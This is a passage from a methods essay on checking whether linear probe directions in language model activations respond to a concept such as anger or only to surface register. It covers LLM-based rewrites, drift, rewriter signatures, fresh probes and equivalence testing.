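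Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that human-written edits are expensive and only approximate the text that would have existed if the concept had been different. They instead generate both the original text and the changed version from a specification that lists the concepts, how they influence one another, a persona for the writer and a template from a real text. To produce the changed version, they change one concept, update whatever depends on it and have a language model write the text again with everything else fixed.

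For the emails, the researcher could specify the same complaint, customer and level of anger in both requests and vary only the register, but the resulting emails may not differ only in register. A model asked for a formal email with 6 points of anger may write one with 4.5, and the researcher would still need readers to rate the emails to detect this.

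## Which checks catch which error?

Readers' grades can catch both errors, but they cost money. Several cheaper checks use scores the researcher already has. The spread and order of the emails can reveal a prototypical shift, and a second measure of anger can reveal weakening. If the projections don't change, the researcher also has to check that the register did change and that the test was large enough to detect an effect.

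### Spread and rank order

A rewriter that turns every complaint into a standard one makes the emails more alike. To check for this, the researcher compares the standard deviations of the ratings and of the projections before and after the rewrite. The researcher does this separately for angry and calm emails, because rewriting can make each group more uniform while pushing the two groups apart, which would keep the overall standard deviation high.

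Projections can change when ratings don't. Suppose half of the angry emails are blunt and half are sarcastic, all rated at 6 points of anger. Direction C responds only to an outright statement of anger, so the projections onto it are 12 for the blunt emails and 0 for the sarcastic ones, with a standard deviation of 6. If the rewriter adds "I am furious" to every email, all the projections become 12 and the standard deviation falls to 0, but the anger ratings stay the same.

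A faithful rewrite can also reduce the spread, by removing real differences in wording. Suppose half of the angry emails were already formal, and register is unrelated to how angry they are. Register then adds 2.25 to the variance of direction B's readings (3² × 0.25). If the total variance is 9, making every email formal lowers it to 6.75, a 25 percent fall without any drift. To tell this case from C's, the researcher can check which emails' readings changed. On B, readings fall only for emails that were originally informal, while on C, they rise only for the sarcastic ones.

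Lower spread can also accompany weakening. In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash passed texts along chains of 100 steps, and texts that began with different emotional intensities converged on a muted tone. Spread could also fall if texts shifted toward stronger anger, so the averages would be needed to distinguish the two. However, asking a model 100 times to share the important parts invites more loss than asking it once to reword a text.

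Small tests can easily miss a drop in variance. When Sourati and colleagues had Gemini Pro rephrase 1,000 Reddit stories, the variance of writing complexity fell by 16 percent, which was not statistically significant. With 50 emails, a standard F-test that ignored the pairing would miss any drop smaller than about 43 percent. Similarity scores wouldn't help, because 87 percent of them were above 0.95 in Sourati and colleagues' study, even though rewriting often reduced the variance substantially.

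The researcher can separately check whether the emails keep their rank order of anger after rewriting. If the rewriter gives every email a standard amount of anger, the angriest originals may no longer be the angriest rewrites. But noisy ratings also change the order, so the researcher needs a second group of readers to grade the same originals as a baseline.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used such a baseline to compare old and new versions of models that grade research proposals. When the same Qwen or Gemma version graded the proposals twice, the rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.82. Between versions it was 0.61 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma, so the new versions changed the ranking by more than noise would. A new Mistral version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, which its average score alone wouldn't have revealed.

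Projections need a different baseline, because rerunning the model on the same text gives practically the same reading. Placebo rewrites can provide one by showing how much rewording alone changes the order.

If the rewriter adds 1.5 points of anger to every email, the spread and rank order of the anger scores don't change. But the added anger is enough to hide B's dependence on register, so the rewrites can pass both checks and still lead to a false invariance verdict.

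### Atypical originals

An average can hide opposite changes in different kinds of text. In Zhang and Yang's study, the new Gemma version was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average, and the interval included zero. But it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

For the same reason, the researcher should report results for sarcastic and blunt emails separately. On direction C, the sarcastic emails rise by 12 and the blunt ones don't change. Register would not easily explain this difference if both kinds were equally informal to begin with.

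The researcher should pick out the atypical emails before seeing the rewrites, using different readers from those who measure the change. Otherwise, some emails would be picked because their typicality ratings were low by chance, and their rewrites would look more typical by comparison. Small subgroups also make changes harder to detect. With 10 sarcastic emails and a standard deviation of 3 for the changes, an average change below about 2.1 units would not be significant. Ten emails are enough to expose C but not a weaker dependence on stock phrases.

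### A second measure of anger

To check for weakening, the researcher measures anger in the same emails before and after the rewrite, using a method that doesn't rely on the direction, such as readers' grades or a text classifier. The table compares the gap between angry and calm emails in three cases. In all three, the direction's AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76.

| Case | Gap in readers' grades | Gap on the direction |
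|---|---|---|
| A, angry emails weakened | 3 → 1.5 | 6 → 3 |
| D, faithful rewrites | 3 → 3 | 6 → 3 |
| B, angry emails weakened | 3 → 1.5 | 6 → 3 |

The grades distinguish A from D, because D lost half its gap while the emails kept all their anger. They don't distinguish A from B, because B's dependence on register affects both groups equally and cancels out of the gap, so the researcher has to compare the averages and adjust for the lost anger.

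A text classifier is cheaper than human readers, but it may also depend on register. If it was trained to detect anger on informal messages full of swear words, it will score faithful formal rewrites as less angry, and the researcher will mistake this for drift. The researcher could first test the classifier on formal and informal emails that people wrote and graded as equally angry. The classifier should also come from a different model than the rewriter, as Utami and Sasano's classifiers did.

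*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* combines several checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct and incorrect answers to 500 exam questions in four registers. Probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUC 0.095 lower on the other three. Claude might have corrected or blurred some of the wrong answers, a form of weakening, but removing the wrong answers that judges had marked as unfaithful did not change performance. The finding also held when Gemini 3 Flash did the rewriting. Claude rewrote the textbook versions too, so a signature common to all its output is unlikely to be the cause.

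These checks make drift a poor explanation for most of the loss. The loss may be larger than reported, though, because the researchers chose the best layer for each register using the same questions they tested on. Using the layer that was best for textbook answers in every register could only have lowered the other scores.

### Training a fresh probe

The researcher can also train a fresh probe on some of the rewrites and test it on the rest, because the activations may still contain the information in another form even if the original direction fails on new wording. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) makes this point about a probe of random networks whose accuracy fell from 21–29 percent to 11–12 percent when the researchers removed the sentence numbers from a text.

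In the email example, a fresh probe helps separate A from D. If the rewrites weakened the anger, the angry and calm emails are harder to tell apart, so the fresh probe's AUC should stay near 0.76, provided A already detected anger as well as any direction could. If the rewrites were faithful, a fresh probe might do much better than D, as Kumar's retrained deception probes did on new styles.

A high AUC shows only that the two groups still differ in some way, not necessarily in anger. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers can identify which model wrote a text with very high accuracy, so a rewriter's signature is easy to detect. If the researcher rewrites only the angry emails, a fresh probe can separate the groups by that signature alone. Devbunova's retrained probe could have done the same.

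Using the same rewriter and prompt for both groups makes it less likely that rewriting will leave a different pattern in each. Separate prompts, such as "keep the anger" for one group and "keep the calm tone" for the other, could introduce such a difference. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes using one model and one prompt to generate all the examples for its concept probes.

Testing the fresh probe on the original emails is also useful because they contain no rewriter signature. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) trained classifiers on rewritten student posts and tested them on the originals, though its purpose was to protect privacy. Classifiers that used embeddings of meaning lost little accuracy with any rewriting method, while the loss for classifiers that used embeddings of style depended on the method. A fresh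 probe that works on both sets of emails probably isn't relying on the signature, but it could still be relying on a topic that is more common in angry emails.

Some researchers also train a probe on randomly shuffled labels. This probe should score about 0.5 on new texts, and a higher score suggests an error in the procedure. But shuffling breaks any link between the labels and the signature, so this control can't show whether the probe trained on the real labels used that link.

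A low AUC can mean there were too few rewrites to train on. With 2,560 numbers per email and only 100 emails, a linear probe can separate almost any two groups of training texts perfectly and then fail on new ones.

### Did the register change?

A direction can pass a rewrite test because the rewriter left the surface feature in place. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured how often a rewriter removes the feature it was told to remove. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one thing, such as a comma. The researchers built detectors of AI-written text from these features, then had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time.

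The change in each feature was divided by that feature's average activation in the training data, so 1 means complete removal. The table shows some of the least and most successful edits.

| Feature the rewriter tried to remove | Change in that feature | Average change in other active features |
|---|---|---|
| General texts: periods and apostrophes | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| General texts: introductory phrases | 0.09 | 0.26 |
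| General texts: opening quotation marks | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Peer reviews: "this" at the start of a sentence | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Peer reviews: the word "paper" | 1.04 | 0.04 |

Across all versions of the experiment, the average change in the targeted feature was between 0.25 and 0.74. Dugan and colleagues explain that a rewrite can rarely remove punctuation without changing the meaning. Even a value near 1 doesn't prove that the feature was removed. The measure doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall, and a feature that was unusually strong in one document could drop by its typical amount and still be present.

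Gemini's attempt to remove periods and apostrophes also unexpectedly made the texts look more machine-written to one detector, whereas switching the feature off inside the model made them look less so. A rewriter signature is a likely reason, since the detector responds to signs of machine writing.

If the email rewriter removed only 16 percent of the informality, direction B would fall by 0.48 units instead of 3. That fall is too small to be significant with 50 emails, so the researcher would reach a false invariance verdict. Dividing the fall by 0.16 gives the right estimate of g on average, but it multiplies the error by about six. Fixing the prompt and rewriting the emails again would be better.

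Readers can grade formality, or the researcher can count contractions, slang and exclamation marks. A formality classifier is convenient, but it may respond to content. If it treats anger as informal, for example, a rewrite that only calms the customer down will look like a successful change of register. *Style or Content?* (2026) tests for this problem by checking whether a style classifier's internal representation of a passage can be matched to the same content in another style.

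### When the projections don't change

Even if the register did change, a non-significant change in projection doesn't show invariance. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner) points out that there may be no meaningful difference, or the study may have been too small or noisy to detect one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of those articles had inferred the absence of an effect from a non-significant result.

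An equivalence test checks whether the change is small enough to ignore. The researcher first sets a margin, say 1 unit in either direction, then runs two tests to see whether the data rule out a fall or a rise of at least that size. If both tests succeed at the 5 percent level, the change counts as equivalent to zero. This happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin.

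The table shows two tests with the same average change on a direction and a standard deviation of 3.

| Emails | Average change | 95% interval | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.5 | −1.35 to 0.35 | −1.21 to 0.21 | neither significant nor equivalent |
| 200 | −0.5 | −0.92 to −0.08 | −0.85 to −0.15 | both significant and equivalent |

With 50 emails, the researcher can't tell whether the direction depends on register. With 200, the researcher finds a real change, but it is smaller than the margin. Going by statistical significance alone, the researcher would pass the direction with 50 emails and fail it with 200.

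The margin should reflect how the direction will be used. If the company's monitor flags emails that score above 9 on direction A, a 1-unit fall in scores would cut the share of angry emails it flags from 84 to 75 percent, and the company can decide whether that is acceptable. Narrower margins require more emails. According to Lakens's figures, if the true change is zero, about 96 pairs give an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 0.3 standard deviations, which is 0.9 units here.

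Researchers should set the margin before they see the results, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) does when it tests whether compressed models perform as well as the originals. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin its data support, so readers can apply their own standard. That margin would be 1.21 units for the 50 emails and 0.85 for the 200. But Zhang and Yang, who also report margins taken from their data, warn that such margins only rule out larger effects and don't establish strict equivalence.

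Some researchers instead compare the confidence intervals for the AUC before and after the rewrite. But overlapping intervals don't show that the two AUCs are equal, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* notes.

An equivalence test also can't detect drift that cancels the surface effect. When added anger offsets B's lost informality, B will pass at any margin if there are enough emails. Lakens warns more generally that "confounds can underlie observed equivalent effects".

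The researcher therefore needs a limit on the drift as well. Suppose the projections changed by less than 1 unit and readers' grades show that average anger changed by less than 0.25 points. With b at 2 units per point, drift contributed less than 0.5 units, so the surface effect must be smaller than 1.5 units. This calculation works only if the researcher knows b and the readers don't mistake formality for calm.

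### What each control shows

| Control | Help with a false surface-bound verdict | Help with a false invariance verdict | What it misses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread and rank order | little | shows emails becoming more alike | the same drift in every email | lost surface variation isn't the cause |
| Separate results for atypical originals | shows whether one kind of email causes the fall | shows stock phrases added to unusual emails | drift common to all kinds | enough atypical emails |
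| Readers' grades of anger and typicality | show lost anger | show added anger or more typical wording | biases that readers share | readers can ignore register |
| Text classifier or model judge | shows lost anger cheaply | shows added anger cheaply | small changes, errors shared with the rewriter | its scores don't depend on register |
| Similarity and entailment scores | show large changes of content | show large changes of content | changes of tone | the concept is part of the literal meaning |
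| Fresh probe | shows whether the groups still differ | little | a signature or other new cue | enough texts and one prompt for both groups |
| Placebo rewrites | remove drift caused by any rewording | remove drift caused by any rewording | drift caused by the change of register | equal drift in both rewrites |
| Round trips | show drift that remains or builds up | show drift that remains or builds up | drift that the way back reverses | a known pattern of drift |
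| Graded edits | convert measured drift into projection units | expose a direction that responds to nothing | the drift itself | the same response to the anger that drifted |
| Crossed design | shows whether formality weakens the response to anger | shows dependence that an ordinary AUC hides | drift in some of the cells | equal anger in both registers |
| Reference direction | shows a fall that both directions share | shows a rise that hides surface dependence | surface dependence that both share | the reference doesn't depend on register |
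| Human-written rewrites | show drift or a signature specific to the model | show drift or a signature specific to the model | drift that people also cause | writers who don't use a model |
| Check of the surface feature | none | exposes edits that left the feature in place | drift | a measure of register that ignores anger |
| Equivalence test | shows when a significant change is too small to matter | exposes tests too small to support invariance | drift that cancels the surface effect | a margin set in advance |

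### An order of work on a small budget

1. Define the concept, write the question for readers and set the margin before making any rewrites.
2. Rewrite about 20 emails and read them next to the originals. Check that they are formal and still angry, and change the prompt if they aren't. This costs almost nothing and would catch gross errors, such as a request for help that has become an exam question.
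3. Rewrite the full set with one prompt for both groups, and make a placebo for each email. Include enough sarcastic and otherwise unusual emails to report them separately.
4. Compare the average projections first, then the AUC, the spread and the rank order.
5. Spend most of the money on readers. If there isn't enough to grade every email, grade a random sample from each group, with extra atypical emails, and give those extra emails less weight in the overall average. Choosing the emails with the largest changes in projection would exaggerate the drift.
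6. Choose any further check by the result. If the projections fell and the grades fell too, use graded edits to estimate how much of the fall the lost anger explains. If the projections fell but the grades didn't, have people rewrite some of the emails to check for a signature. If the projections didn't change, look at typicality and the size of the surface change before paying for more emails to narrow the interval.
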